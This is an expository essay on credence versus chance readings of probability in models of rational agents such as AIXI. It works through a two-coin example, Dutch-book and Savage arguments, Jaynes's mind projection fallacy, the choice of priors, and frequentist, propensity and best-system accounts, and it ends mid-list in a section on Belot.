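# Belief and physical-sampling readings of probability in the theory of agents

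## What a probability in a model of an agent can refer to

A model of a rational agent describes a system that receives observations, forms expectations about later ones and chooses its actions accordingly. There are two main ways to read the probabilities in such a model. On the belief reading, a probability is how strongly a reasoner expects something, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. This is called a credence, and two reasoners with different evidence can hold different credences without either having made a mistake. On the sampling reading, a probability describes the process that generates the observations, and it would have the same value even if nobody reasoned about it. A probability of this kind, which belongs to the world, is called a chance.

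Statisticians have disputed the meaning of probability for about a century and a half, though they agree almost entirely on its axioms, as LaValle notes in *Bayesians vs. frequentists* (2020). The dispute is especially sharp in the theory of agents, because its standard models contain a reasoner and a process outside the reasoner, and assign a probability distribution to each. The main example here is AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, which Hutter (2003) describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. AIXI weighs every environment that a computer program could simulate and plans against all of them at once. No real machine can run it, but Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) present it in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* as the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour, and recent work on idealised agents still starts from its definitions.

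### Agent, environment and mixture

The agent and environment interact in cycles. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The agent's policy selects each action based on the history so far. An environment assigns a probability to every possible percept, given the history and the latest action. The true environment, written μ, is the one assumed to generate the agent's percepts.

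In some problems, such as weather forecasting, the agent's actions do not affect what it observes next. The belief and physical-sampling readings already differ in this simpler case, so the notation below omits actions and treats each observation as a single bit.

A probability measure on binary sequences is a function ν that gives each finite string x a number ν(x) between 0 and 1, subject to two conditions:

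ν(empty string) = 1 and ν(x) = ν(x0) + ν(x1).

The number ν(x) is the probability that the infinite sequence begins with x. By the second condition, the probabilities of the two continuations of x, x0 and x1, add up to ν(x). The probability that bit b follows x is then ν(b | x) = ν(xb) / ν(x), which is defined when ν(x) > 0.

The agent does not know μ. It has a hypothesis class, a finite or countable set of candidate environments, and gives each candidate ν a positive weight w(ν), with all the weights summing to 1. These weights are its prior, the credences it holds before any observation. From them it forms the mixture

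ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x),

the average of all the hypotheses, weighted by the prior. When a new bit b arrives, the agent conditionalises, which means that it replaces each credence by the credence conditional on what it has observed:

w(ν | xb) = w(ν | x) · ν(b | x) / ξ(b | x).

A hypothesis gains weight if it gave the new bit a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave the bit a lower one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formulas with actions put back in.

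Computability determines which hypotheses the class may contain. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. A function is computable if some Turing machine, given any argument, stops after finitely many steps with the function's value on its tape. Because probabilities may have endless decimal expansions, a measure ν is called computable if one program, given any string x and any positive tolerance, returns a fraction within that tolerance of ν(x). Hutter assumes only that the true environment is computable in this sense, and gives simpler environments more weight in the prior.

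### Two coins

Suppose someone tosses a coin repeatedly and the agent considers two hypotheses. The tosses are independent under both, but the probability of heads is 0.3 under the first and 0.7 under the second. The agent gives each hypothesis a prior weight of 0.5. The second hypothesis is in fact true.

The two hypotheses start with equal weight, so the probability of heads on the first toss is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. The probability of two heads in a row is 0.09 under the 0.3 hypothesis and 0.49 under the 0.7 hypothesis. If the first two tosses land heads, conditionalising changes the weights to 0.09/0.58 ≈ 0.16 and 0.49/0.58 ≈ 0.84.

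| Tosses so far | Weight of the 0.3 coin | Weight of the 0.7 coin | Heads next, under ξ | Heads next, under μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| heads | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.7 |
| heads, heads | 0.155 | 0.845 | 0.638 | 0.7 |
| heads, heads, tails | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.7 |

The last column is constant because each toss has the same chance of heads whatever came before. Under the mixture, the probability of heads depends on the earlier tosses, and a tail undoes the effect of one head.

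The 0.7 in the last column seems to be a fact about the coin and the way someone tosses it, and in a long run of tosses about seventy per cent would land heads. The prior weight of 0.5 describes the agent's state of information, since the coin on the table is one of the two coins and not a mixture of both. The weight of 0.845 also describes the agent's information, because it rose from 0.5 while the coin stayed the same. The 0.638 is the agent's credence in heads after seeing two heads, and no coin in the example has that chance of landing heads. Another agent who had seen two tails instead would correctly arrive at 0.362 for the same coin.

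The 0.3 is harder to interpret because, if the coin on the table is the 0.7 coin, nothing present has a chance of 0.3. On the sampling reading, the number describes the process that would have generated the tosses if the 0.3 hypothesis had been true. On the belief reading, it is a conditional credence, which is how strongly the agent would expect heads if it were certain of that hypothesis.

Placing chances inside the hypotheses and credences over them is natural but not compulsory. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that physics largely determines how a coin will land once it has left the hand, so anyone who knew the exact conditions would give heads a probability near 0 or 1. The 0.7 would then measure people's ignorance of the spin and the air. One can also extend the sampling reading to the probabilities over hypotheses. If the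 coin came from a well-mixed bag with equal numbers of both kinds, then 0.5 is as much a chance as 0.7 is.

### Both readings in one theory

Hutter allows both readings when he introduces μ. He begins with an agent in a deterministic environment, then replaces that environment with a probability distribution over deterministic environments, which he says "might be interpreted in two ways". Either the environment itself behaves randomly, or it is deterministic and the distribution represents incomplete information about which environment is the real one. Combinations are also possible. For the agent that knows μ, he adopts the first interpretation.

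The formulas fit either reading, as two tosses of the 0.7 coin show. A reasoner may be sure that one of four fixed scripts (heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads or tails-tails) already determines the tosses, but unsure which. If the reasoner gives the scripts weights of 0.49, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09 respectively, every string gets the same probability as it would from a genuinely random coin. Hutter generalises this to agents that act: the probability of a series of percepts equals the summed weight of all deterministic environments that would return those percepts to the given actions. An agent that plans with the distribution over scripts chooses the same actions as one that plans with the random environment, so neither its behaviour nor the observations can show which interpretation of μ is right.

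In discussing prediction, Hutter uses μ for the true or objective probability and ξ for a subjective belief. He remarks that the subjective interpretation is the most relevant one in AI, but his argument needs both. The agent does not know μ, so its rule for choosing actions uses ξ instead. But μ appears in the theorems that support the rule, because they concern how close the agent's predictions come to μ. In the coin example, one can compute 0.638 without knowing that the coin is the 0.7 coin, but one needs to know this to say that 0.638 is still 0.062 too low.

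Even a single formula can mix the two readings. In the lecture slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter labels the terms of Bayes' rule, marking the prior and posterior of a hypothesis as subjective probabilities and the probability of the data under the hypothesis as an objective one. The calculation that gives the weight of 0.845 therefore multiplies credences by chances.

A similar combination appears in the error bound that Rathmanner and Hutter give for the mixture. They measure the distance between its prediction and the true probability at step t by

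hₜ = Σ (√ξ(b | x) − √μ(b | x))²,

where the sum runs over the possible next symbols b and x is the string observed before step t. The expected total of these distances, over infinitely many steps, is at most ln(1/w(μ)). For the coins this is ln 2, or about 0.693, and the first toss accounts for about 0.042 of it. Since an infinite series of such terms can only have a finite sum if the terms shrink towards zero, the predictions approach the true probabilities. The word "expected" in this result refers to an average taken with μ. The bound therefore compares a credence with a chance, averages the difference by chance, and limits it by a prior credence. Yet the same treatise defends a subjectivist view of probability, and its authors insist that even a well-tested value of 0.5 for an urn is "still a belief and not an inherent property".

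Recent papers still use both vocabularies. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives AIXI a "belief distribution" alongside a true environment μ. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts "true" in quotation marks when it introduces the environment that the agent does not know. Meulemans and colleagues write of an agent's beliefs converging to a ground truth, but they explain a measure in general as the probability that a sampled sequence starts with a given string. That explanation covers ξ as well as μ, although in the coin example nobody samples anything from ξ. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "probability" alone which kind of quantity a theorem about agents concerns, though this doesn't make the mathematics wrong.

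### Two senses of "frequentist" and two of "Bayesian"

The usual names for the opposing camps are also confusing, because each refers both to a view about what probability means and to something else.

Frequentism defines a probability as the limit of a relative frequency. In LaValle's example of a fair coin, the probability of heads is one half, meaning that the proportion of heads approaches one half as the number of independent tosses tends to infinity. A strict frequentist therefore objects to talk of the probability that the next toss lands heads. Frequentism is only one version of the sampling reading. Hutter distinguishes it from the broader objectivist view that probabilities are real aspects of the world. On that view, probabilities can also apply to events that nobody can repeat under the same conditions.

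"Frequentist" can also describe a standard for judging methods. LaValle defines the frequentist risk of a decision rule by holding the unknown truth θ fixed and averaging the loss over all the data that θ could produce. A guarantee in this sense must hold for every θ, without averaging over a prior. For agents, this means it must hold in every environment. For example, one rule for telling a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads from one with a 0.3 chance is to toss it three times and name the 0.7 coin if most tosses are heads, and the 0.3 coin otherwise. If the coin is the 0.7 coin, the rule fails when at most one toss lands heads, which has probability 0.027 + 0.189 = 0.216. By symmetry, it is equally likely to fail with the 0.3 coin, so the error rate is 21.6 per cent whichever coin it is.

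"Bayesian" has two similar senses. For Rathmanner and Hutter, being a Bayesian essentially means reading probabilities as beliefs and updating them consistently. They call it a gross simplification to equate this with using Bayes' formula, because the formula follows from the axioms of probability and anyone can use it. In much of statistics and machine learning, however, the word refers to a method of calculation in which one chooses a prior, forms the mixture and conditionalises. One participant in the forum dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* uses it this way when he expresses some enthusiasm for "Bayesian" approaches to bandits, which are problems of repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs. His example is Thompson sampling, an algorithm that draws a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acts as if it were true. One can run this algorithm without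 any opinion on what the weights mean.

All of these choices can be combined in the coin example. If the coin is drawn from the well-mixed bag, the Bayesian calculation uses only chances. Among many draws in which the first two tosses land heads, 84.5 per cent of them produced the 0.7 coin, and 63.8 per cent of them give heads on the third toss. Without the bag, the same figures are credences. A Bayesian method can also have a frequentist guarantee. The bound of ln 2 holds for each coin separately, and an agent that starts with equal weights and names the coin with the greater weight after three tosses follows the majority rule, so it has the same error rate. Someone who thinks that all probabilities are credences can also accept that error rate, reading it as a credence in failure conditional on each coin.

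The standards can favour different rules under either reading. If nine in ten coins in the bag are 0.3 coins, the rule with the fewest errors on average is to guess the 0.7 coin only after three heads in a row. This rule fails in 9 per cent of all draws, against 21.6 per cent for the majority rule, but it fails 65.7 per cent of the time when the coin is the 0.7 coin. An agent with no bag, but with a credence of 0.9 that its coin is the 0.3 coin, faces the same choice between the two rules with the same numbers.

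## Probability as a reasoner's degree of belief

On the belief reading, every probability in a model of an agent is a credence, including the 0.3 and 0.7 of the two coins. People who hold this view usually explain it with a coin that has already landed. *Subjective probability* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a short article by a writer on AI and rationality, describes someone who flips a coin and slaps it against their wrist. The coin shows either heads or tails, and the uncertainty about which is a fact about the person.

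His earlier essay *Probability is Subjectively Objective* (2008) adds a friend who got a brief, partly informative peek. The friend gives heads a probability of 0.6, while the other person stays at 0.5, and each probability is correct given that person's information. If the friend thought they saw heads, and such glimpses are right six times in ten, Bayes' rule raises the friend's probability from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6.

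Neither credence is true or false, but one can turn out more accurate than the other. In *Qualitatively Confused* (2008), Yudkowsky measures accuracy by the base-2 logarithm of the probability someone gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero. If the coin shows heads, the friend scores about −0.74 bits, and if it shows tails, about −1.32 bits. The other person scores −1 bit either way. By the friend's own credences, the peek improves the expected score by about 0.03 bits.

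### Bets, preferences and consistency

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, argued in the 1920s and 1930s that beliefs should obey the same axioms as frequencies because a reasoner whose beliefs violate them would accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a reasoner's credence in an event is the price at which it would buy or sell a ticket that returns 1.00 if the event happens. To avoid a certain loss, its credences in rain and no rain must sum to 1. If they are 0.6 and 0.5, it will pay 1.10 for the two tickets, but exactly one will win, so it loses 0.10 whether or not it rains. If they are 0.4 and 0.5, a bookmaker can buy both tickets from the reasoner for 0.90 and collect 1.00.

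A set of bets like this, each acceptable by itself but certain to lose money together, is called a Dutch book. Nobody can make one against a reasoner whose credences obey the axioms, because each ticket then has an expected profit of zero by those credences. Any finite collection of tickets therefore has an expected profit of zero too, and an amount that averages zero cannot be negative in every case.

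A similar argument supports conditionalisation. Suppose the reasoner gives 0.5 to a cloudy morning and 0.8 to rain given a cloudy morning, but would move only to 0.6 on actually seeing clouds. The bookmaker sells it a ticket on rain for 0.80, with the money back if the morning is clear. For another 0.05, the bookmaker sells it a ticket that returns 0.10 if the morning is cloudy. Both prices are fair by the reasoner's credences. If clouds appear, the bookmaker buys back the rain ticket for 0.60, so the reasoner loses 0.20 on that ticket and gains 0.05 on the other. If the morning is clear, it loses 0.05. The bookmaker has to know how the reasoner will update, but needs no information about the weather. (Updateless decision theory, in which an agent keeps to the policy that its prior recommends, does without this step.)

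The argument assumes that credences fix betting prices, but in some ordinary cases they don't. Rathmanner and Hutter mention poker, where a player who bluffs bets more than the hand is worth. David Matolcsi's forum post *Probabilities are not the right concept* gives a different kind of case. One might test whether someone's credence in hyperinflation is above 10 per cent by asking whether they would prefer one dollar if there is no hyperinflation or ten dollars if there is. But suppose their credence is 20 per cent and hyperinflation would leave a dollar with a tenth of its value. The first offer is then worth $0.80 to them and the second only $0.20, so they would choose the first, which suggests a credence below 10 per cent.

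The statistician Leonard Savage replaced bets for money with preferences in general. His theorem of 1954 is about acts, each of which gives some outcome in every possible state of the world. Roughly, it assumes that:

- the person can rank all acts, without cycles, and is not indifferent between all of them;
- the ranking of two acts depends only on the states in which their outcomes differ (the sure-thing principle);
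- the person ranks outcomes the same way whatever the state;
- which of two events the person would rather stake a prize on does not depend on the prize;
- one can divide the states so finely that changing the outcome in any one part never reverses a strict preference.

Savage derives from these assumptions a single probability function and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit. The person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility under these functions. Someone who would rather get a piece of chocolate if it rains than if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.5 gives rain a probability above 0.5. Their exact probability for rain is the threshold at which they are indifferent between the two.

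Hyperinflation is also a problem, because a dollar is worth less in some states of the world than in others. Matolcsi therefore looks for a prize with a steadier value and settles on a happy planet that appears somewhere far away. He finds this good enough for questions about rain or inflation, but it fails for the question of whether one lives in a simulation, because nobody has specified whether the planet would appear inside the simulation or outside it.

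The physicist Richard Cox derived the rules of probability without using bets or preferences. As Rathmanner and Hutter state his 1946 axioms, the degree of belief in B given A is a real number, Bel(B | A). The belief in "not B" is a function of the belief in B, and the belief in "B and C" is a function of Bel(B | A) and Bel(C | B and A). Both functions are twice differentiable. Since "B and C and D" means the same however one groups it, each grouping must give the same degree of belief. Only multiplication does this, apart from changes of scale, and the rule for "not B" then makes the beliefs in B and "not B" sum to 1. A reasoner who gave odds of 3 to 2 instead of a probability of 0.6 would be using another scale for the same system. The proof also needs enough propositions for its equations to hold over a continuous range of values.

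Davis (2013), a critic of how AI researchers use these theorems, grants in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* that they give elegant reasons to apply probability and expected utility to uncertainty and preference of any kind. Mathematicians originally developed probability for sample spaces and expected utility for gambling.

### The mind projection fallacy

The theorems show that credences can be probabilities, but they don't rule out other kinds of probability. In *Probability Theory as Logic*, the physicist Jaynes (1990) went further and argued that it is a mistake to look for probabilities in nature, which he called the mind projection fallacy. People commit it when they treat something they imagined as a real property of nature, or when they take their own ignorance to mean that nature is undetermined. For example, someone who says that a coin has a 50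 per cent probability of heads, in the way that it has a weight, projects onto the coin their own inability to tell how it will land. Jaynes found the same mistake in statistics, where people treat being "random" or "stationary" as a property like mass or length.

One of his arguments shows that conditional probabilities need not follow causes. Suppose a detector registers particles at an average rate of λ per hour, and that, given λ, the counts in separate periods are independent. The number of counts in the first hour then gives no help in predicting the second. But suppose someone already knows that there were n₂ counts in t₂ hours and wants to know how many of them, n₁, came in the first t₁ hours. The answer is

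p(n₁ | n₂) = C(n₂, n₁) · (t₁/t₂)^n₁ · (1 − t₁/t₂)^(n₂ − n₁),

where C(n₂, n₁) is the number of ways to choose n₁ counts out of n₂. The rate λ has dropped out. If λ is 3, one should expect three counts in the first hour. On learning that the total for two hours was ten, one should expect five, and it would still be five if λ were 8. The total cannot have acted backwards on the first hour, so only the reasoner's information has changed. This is a good argument against treating every conditional probability as a physical influence. It does less damage to frequentism, because in a long series of two-hour runs with ten counts each, the first hour does contain five on average.

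Jaynes also denied that data could show a process to be random. He argued that one could write a hundred different computer programs that each fix the time of the next count by some complicated rule, and that all produce the long-run frequencies expected of independent counts. An experimenter who found no rule would have shown only that the search had failed. Jaynes applied this to quantum theory and rejected the claim that individual quantum events have no causes. But his argument doesn't show that such causes exist, even if no experiment can establish that they are absent. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *Probability is in the Mind* (2008) similarly argues that the existence of a probability based on ignorance does not by itself rule out another kind that belongs to the world.

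### Single events and deterministic worlds

The belief reading applies directly to events that happen only once. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a horse race in which odds of 3 to 1 express a credence of 0.25 that a particular horse will win. Stating this as a frequency would require a class of similar races. But the track, the opponents, the weather and the horse's age all matter, and a class of races that match on all of these may contain only this one.

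Yudkowsky's example in *Probability is Subjectively Objective* is the ten trillionth decimal digit of pi, which involves no physical process and which he believed nobody knew at the time. A person who can't compute the digit has reason to assign a probability of 0.1 to its being a 4, and would be foolish to turn down a bet that risks 1 dollar to win 1,000 if it is any other digit. The probability axioms require certainty about every mathematical fact, a difficulty known as logical omniscience, so we need a theory of reasoners with limited powers of calculation to account for this credence.

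*Probability is in the Mind* has a harder case for the opposing view. Someone learns that a coin is biased, but not in which direction or by how much, then flips it and covers it. The frequentist in the essay refuses to give heads a probability of 0.5, since that is the one value the biased coin cannot have. For Yudkowsky 0.5 is simply the right number for a person who knows nothing that favours either side. It does not commit that person to thinking the coin fair. The agent with the two coins also started at 0.5, but its credence in two heads in a row was 0.29, where a fair coin would give 0.25. (De Finetti's representation theorem starts from credences about tosses and recovers weights over possible biases.)

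The same reading also applies in a deterministic world. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that flips coins and gets heads half the time, watched by a robot that can predict each flip with 90 per cent accuracy. He argues that an onlooker's 0.5 and the robot's figure fit different states of information, and that neither is the "real" probability. Another commenter on the essay explains this with a picture from Jaynes, in which every way the coin could leave the hand is coloured black if the coin would land heads and white if it would land tails. The patches alternate so finely that any ordinary measurement covers many of both colours. The observer therefore sees only grey, and its shade is the observer's probability of heads. More precise measurement narrows the region until it is nearly all black or all white. However, the pattern of patches is a physical fact about how coins move, and someone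 who wants to argue that chances exist in the world can start from it.

### The choice of prior

Coherence doesn't determine which probabilities a reasoner should start with. In *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, Yudkowsky considers someone born with a credence of 0.9 in winning a lottery with a hundred million tickets. This person would expect to do worse by switching to one in a hundred million, just as everyone else would expect to do worse by switching to 0.9. The draw doesn't show which probability was correct, because the ticket either wins or loses. Matolcsi has a similar worry about a man who assigns a 50 per cent probability to Bigfoot standing in the next room. If credences are purely subjective, it is hard to explain why his estimate is worse than anyone else's.

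More evidence doesn't always help, as Davis shows with two imaginary experiments. In one, people who don't know that all Roman Catholic priests are men look at photographs of randomly chosen priests, all of them male, and estimate the probability that all priests are male. A reasonable prior gives 0.1 to "all male", 0.1 to "all female" and spreads the remaining 0.8 evenly over the proportions in between. After eleven photographs, the probability that all priests are male is 0.6. Another prior treats the sex of each of the 400,000 priests as a separate toss of a fair coin. Each photograph then gives information about only one priest, and after k photographs the probability is 2^−(400,000 − k). This seems absurd for priests, but the same kind of prior is about right in the other experiment, where the photographs show babies born in Brazil last year. Both priors satisfy every axiom of probability.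 Davis considers someone who uses the wrong prior far more irrational than the subjects of a well-known experiment who judged a conjunction more probable than one of its parts, although only those subjects violated the axioms.

Davis also objects that the theorems prove only that some probabilistic model exists for a coherent reasoner, and that model may be too large to be useful. A general model of k propositions has 2^k − 1 independent numbers, which is over a million for twenty propositions, while a usable model needs closer to k or k². Davis gives the example of a job exam with ten questions and a pass mark of five. Nine in ten candidates who pass are hired, and nine in ten who fail are rejected. A simple rule that predicts an offer for everyone with five or more correct answers is right 90 per cent of the time. A network that links each answer directly to the decision has a table of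 1,024 numbers and needs about a million training examples. One with hidden variables has 84 numbers. One could attach a probability of 0.9 to the simple rule and call the result a probabilistic model, but this would not improve the rule.

These criticisms concern how useful the theorems are for building a system or modelling human thought. Davis calls the practical usefulness of probabilistic models in AI indisputable, and he does not dispute what probability means. But he doubts that people have the credences in question. Subjects asked for a number between 0 and 1 will give one, but a different procedure would produce a different number.

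The doubt is stronger for large hypothesis classes. In *Testing for Priors*, Lopez-Wild discusses statisticians who want to estimate a distribution without assuming anything about its shape. Their prior has to cover all probability distributions on the real line, and it generally takes infinitely many numbers to specify one. He writes that it is unreasonable to expect anyone to have precise beliefs about such a space. In practice, statisticians choose a few of the numbers and let a standard construction supply the rest, partly to keep the calculations manageable. The resulting prior only partly represents their beliefs.

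### Replies from the belief side

Jaynes held that people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. He recommended writing P(A | I) instead of P(A), where I stands for that information. On this view, the lottery optimist would be wrong about what the information supports. To find the right prior, objective Bayesians such as Jaynes list what they know as constraints and choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, −Σ p ln p, among those that satisfy them. For example, if they know only that the expected score of a six-sided die is 4.5, the probabilities rise from about 0.05 for a one to about 0.35 for a six.

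But the result depends on how the reasoner describes the problem. If the unknowns are the individual tosses of a coin, maximum entropy makes them independent, and the credence in heads stays at 0.5 after any number of heads. If the reasoner instead spreads credence evenly over the possible biases, the credence in heads rises to 2/3 after one head. Davis's two priors for the priests differ in much the same way, and he sees no way for maximum entropy to choose one for priests and the other for babies. A reasoner can mix both priors and let the data decide. Davis objects that such mixtures are made up after the fact, and that they have to be most complicated where the reasoner knows least.

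Imprecise credences let a reasoner avoid choosing a single prior. A reasoner might have a set of priors whose probabilities for rain run from 0.4 to 0.6, and pay at most 0.40 for a ticket that returns 1.00 if it rains and 0.40 for one that returns 1.00 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost 0.80 and return 1.00, so the reasoner is safe from this kind of Dutch book. But the reasoner must give up Cox's assumption that a belief is one real number and Savage's assumption that a person can rank any two acts. When the best action differs between priors in the set, the reasoner also needs another rule for choosing.

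Lopez-Wild shows how a set of priors could come from judgements people can actually make. A statistician who cannot give a probability to every sequence of tosses may still find 111111000000 surprising. The method uses a program that lists such sequences in stages, each narrower than the last. A prior is compatible with the list if it gives the sequences in stage n a total probability of at most 2^−n. Lopez-Wild proves that at least one computable prior is always compatible, and argues that in the long run all compatible priors are about equally good. The statistician still picks one at the end, so Lopez-Wild treats imprecision as a step towards a single prior.

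Subjective Bayesians such as Savage and de Finetti accept that coherence leaves the prior open, and deny that this is a defect. Ramsey had already moved in this direction in a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*. He had first treated subjective probability as a matter of psychology, but in the note he treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. Logic similarly forbids contradictions without supplying premises. The man who expects Bigfoot may therefore be consistent, and other people can still call his estimate wrong given what they know about rooms and animals. If he opens the door and finds nobody, he scores −1 bit and they score almost zero.

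This answers the objection as far as the meaning of probability goes, but someone building an agent needs more than coherence. Davis describes a subject whose credence in "all priests are male" is 0.1 at the start, 0.9 after one or two photographs, and 0.1 again from the third onwards. Even these credences are coherent if the subject has suitable beliefs about how many photographs the experimenter means to show.

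## Probability as a property of the process that produces observations

On the sampling reading, an environment is a mechanism that draws each observation, and μ describes how it draws them. Belot (2024), in *Unprincipled*, compares a measure to a book of instructions for building a world. Nature tosses a coin of a stated bias to fix the first state, then looks up the history so far to find the bias of the coin that fixes the next state. For the 0.7 coin, the instruction is the same at every step.

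The main argument for this reading is that it explains why frequencies are stable. If tosses of a coin are independent and each has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, the probability is about 96 per cent that between 670 and 730 of the next thousand tosses will be heads. Someone else who tosses the coin in the same way should get a similar count, whatever either person believes. A credence of 0.7 would not explain this, because expecting heads has no effect on the coin. Such probabilities also do not seem to need a reasoner. About half the radium atoms in a rock decay within 1,600 years, and this was true before anyone existed to have credences about them.

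A deterministic mechanism can also produce stable frequencies. In Jaynes's picture of black and white patches, suppose the black patches, which lead to heads, cover 70 per cent of every small region in the space of possible tosses. People who toss very differently will all get about 70 per cent heads, as long as each person's tosses spread smoothly over many patches. This smooth spread is an extra assumption, and a defender of chance still has to explain what kind of probability it involves.

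The usefulness of past frequencies is weaker evidence for chances than it may appear. Lomnitz and Feder (2013), in *A Universal Probability Assignment for Prediction of Individual Sequences*, study a predictor that counts how often each outcome has occurred, adds a small random number to each count, and acts as if the resulting proportions were the true probabilities. With two outcomes and losses of at most 1, its average expected loss over n steps exceeds that of the best fixed choice by at most 8/√n, which is 0.08 after 10,000 steps. This holds for every sequence, including one an opponent wrote down in advance, so relying on frequencies can be useful even where there is no chance process. But the guarantee is only relative to fixed choices. Lomnitz and Feder think it would be far-fetched to call this the reason people use probabilities, and they point to the regularity of many natural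 processes.

### Chances as frequencies

The simplest account identifies a chance with an actual frequency. The Victorian logician John Venn, discussing the proportion of male to female births, wrote that probability is nothing but that proportion. On this view, now called finite frequentism, the chance of heads is the number of heads divided by the number of tosses, which anyone can measure.

Alan Hájek's *"Mises Redux" – Redux* (1997) gives fifteen arguments against finite frequentism, which defines an event's probability as its relative frequency in actual trials. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Interpretations of Probability*, repeats several of the problems. The chance of heads would be undefined for a coin that is never tossed, although a coin that is never measured still has a diameter. A coin tossed once would have a chance of 0 or 1. After n tosses the chance could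 only be a multiple of 1/n, which excludes the irrational values that occur in physics. The definition also rules out misleading samples, because it equates the chance with the observed frequency. Yet if the chance of heads is 0.7, the probability of exactly 700 heads in a thousand tosses is less than 3 per cent, so the frequency should usually differ slightly from the chance.

Hans Reichenbach and Richard von Mises, among others, therefore defined a chance as the limit of the frequency in an infinite sequence of trials. Actual sequences of tosses are finite, so the limit has to be the one that would result if the tosses went on forever. This view, called hypothetical frequentism, allows chances of any value and lets a finite sample mislead, but it makes chances depend on what would happen in tosses that never take place. It also makes them depend on the order of the trials. The sequence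 010101... has a limiting frequency of 1s of one half. Moving the 1s to every fourth place gives 00010001..., which has a limit of one quarter even though the tosses are the same. Tosses on a train that moves back and forth could naturally be ordered by position along the track as well as by time.

A further objection is that no finite record determines the limit. After 700 heads in a thousand tosses, the limit could still be 0.2, or there could be no limit at all. The same record also has a positive probability under every chance strictly between 0 and 1. This is a serious objection to defining chances as limits, because observations never constrain the limit. It is less serious for someone who treats a chance as a hypothesis about the coin, because the record fits some hypotheses far better than others. The record is more than 10³⁵ times as probable if the chance of heads is 0.7 as it is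 if the coin is fair. One can reject the fair-coin hypothesis on this basis and still admit that the rejection might be wrong.

Hájek gave further arguments against the hypothetical version in *Fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism* (2009). One reply is that the infinite sequence was never meant literally. Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, reports a rough consensus that frequentism still fails as an analysis of what probabilities are, and treats hypothetical frequencies as approximations. A limit of 0.7 can be a convenient description of long finite runs, but if it is only that, something else has to explain why the runs have the frequencies they do.

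### Reference classes and single events

A frequency depends on which class of things is counted. Hájek considers his own probability of living to 80. He belongs to the classes of men, non-smokers, and philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname, and the proportion who reach 80 presumably differs between them. Other classes give frequencies that hardly anyone would call chances. For example, Hájek, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle and Mount Everest form a class in which half the members are under seven feet tall.

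Von Mises accepted that a probability always belongs to a particular sequence, and concluded that the phrase "probability of death" means nothing when applied to one person. Hájek answers that the phrase would then mean nothing for a billion people either, because von Mises's theory requires infinite sequences.

Models of agents avoid the reference class problem by stipulating that the probability μ(b | x) is conditional on the whole history x, which includes everything the agent has observed. Outside the model, someone still has to choose a class, because a person who knew the spin of the coin could condition on that as well. The stipulation also makes the problem of single events harder, because an agent reaches any particular history of a thousand observations at most once. We can pool tosses of the 0.7 coin, since the chance is the same after every history, but there may be nothing to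 pool in an environment where each observation depends on all the earlier ones. Frequentism therefore gives μ a meaning only in environments with enough repetition, while agents like AIXI have to deal with every computable environment.

### Propensities

Propensity theories allow single events to have chances. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1910 that a die has a "would-be", a property similar to a person's habit, which shows itself fully only in an endless series of throws. Karl Popper proposed in 1957 that the tendency belongs to the whole experimental set-up, not to the die alone. He wanted to make sense of statements in quantum mechanics about single events, such as "this radium atom has a probability of one half of decaying within 1,600 years". Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, an explanatory article for readers interested in AI, calls the propensity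 view perhaps the most intuitive.

For Popper, a chance of 0.7 is the tendency of a repeatable set-up to produce a sequence in which the limiting frequency is 0.7. Critics reply that this relies so heavily on limits that it risks turning back into von Mises's theory. Ronald Giere dropped the limits and attributed the tendency to each single trial. A single trial can then have a chance, but the link between chances and frequencies needs an explanation. The probability axioms supply part of it, because many independent trials, each with a propensity of 0.7, have a very high joint propensity to produce a frequency near 0.7. To conclude that people should expect such a frequency, one also needs the rule that credences should follow known chances, which the philosopher David Lewis called the Principal Principle.

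Jaynes's particle detector raises another difficulty, because knowing the two-hour total changes the probability of an earlier count, but a tendency can't act backwards in time. A defender of propensities can answer that only the forward probabilities are tendencies, and that the backward ones follow from them by arithmetic. This answer suits models of agents well, since μ(b | x) is always the probability of the next observation given the past.

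### Chances as part of the best summary

Some philosophers distrust tendencies that nobody can observe apart from their results, and try to reduce chances to patterns in what actually happens. Lewis's Best System account is the leading theory of this kind. On this account, there are many ways to summarise the complete history of a world, some of which use probabilities. The best summary is the one that best balances simplicity, informativeness and fit with the events, and the chances are the probabilities in that summary.

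This repairs several faults of frequentism. A single radium atom has a chance of decaying because the best summary covers all radium atoms. The chance can also differ from the frequency. If heads made up 50.03 per cent of all tosses, the best summary could still use a law with a chance of 0.5 because that law is so much simpler. Grouping the Eiffel Tower with the sandcastle is not a problem either, since such a class would not help anyone summarise the world.

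Belot makes the idea exact with a simplified model. A world is an infinite sequence of bits, one for the state at each moment. A theory of chance is a map L that assigns probability measures to worlds, where L(S) is the law of chance at the world S. The map may leave some worlds out, and these are lawless. It must satisfy two conditions for every law λ that it uses:

- the set of worlds with the law λ is one to which probability measures assign a value (technically, a Borel set);
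- λ gives this set a probability above zero, so that no law rules itself out.

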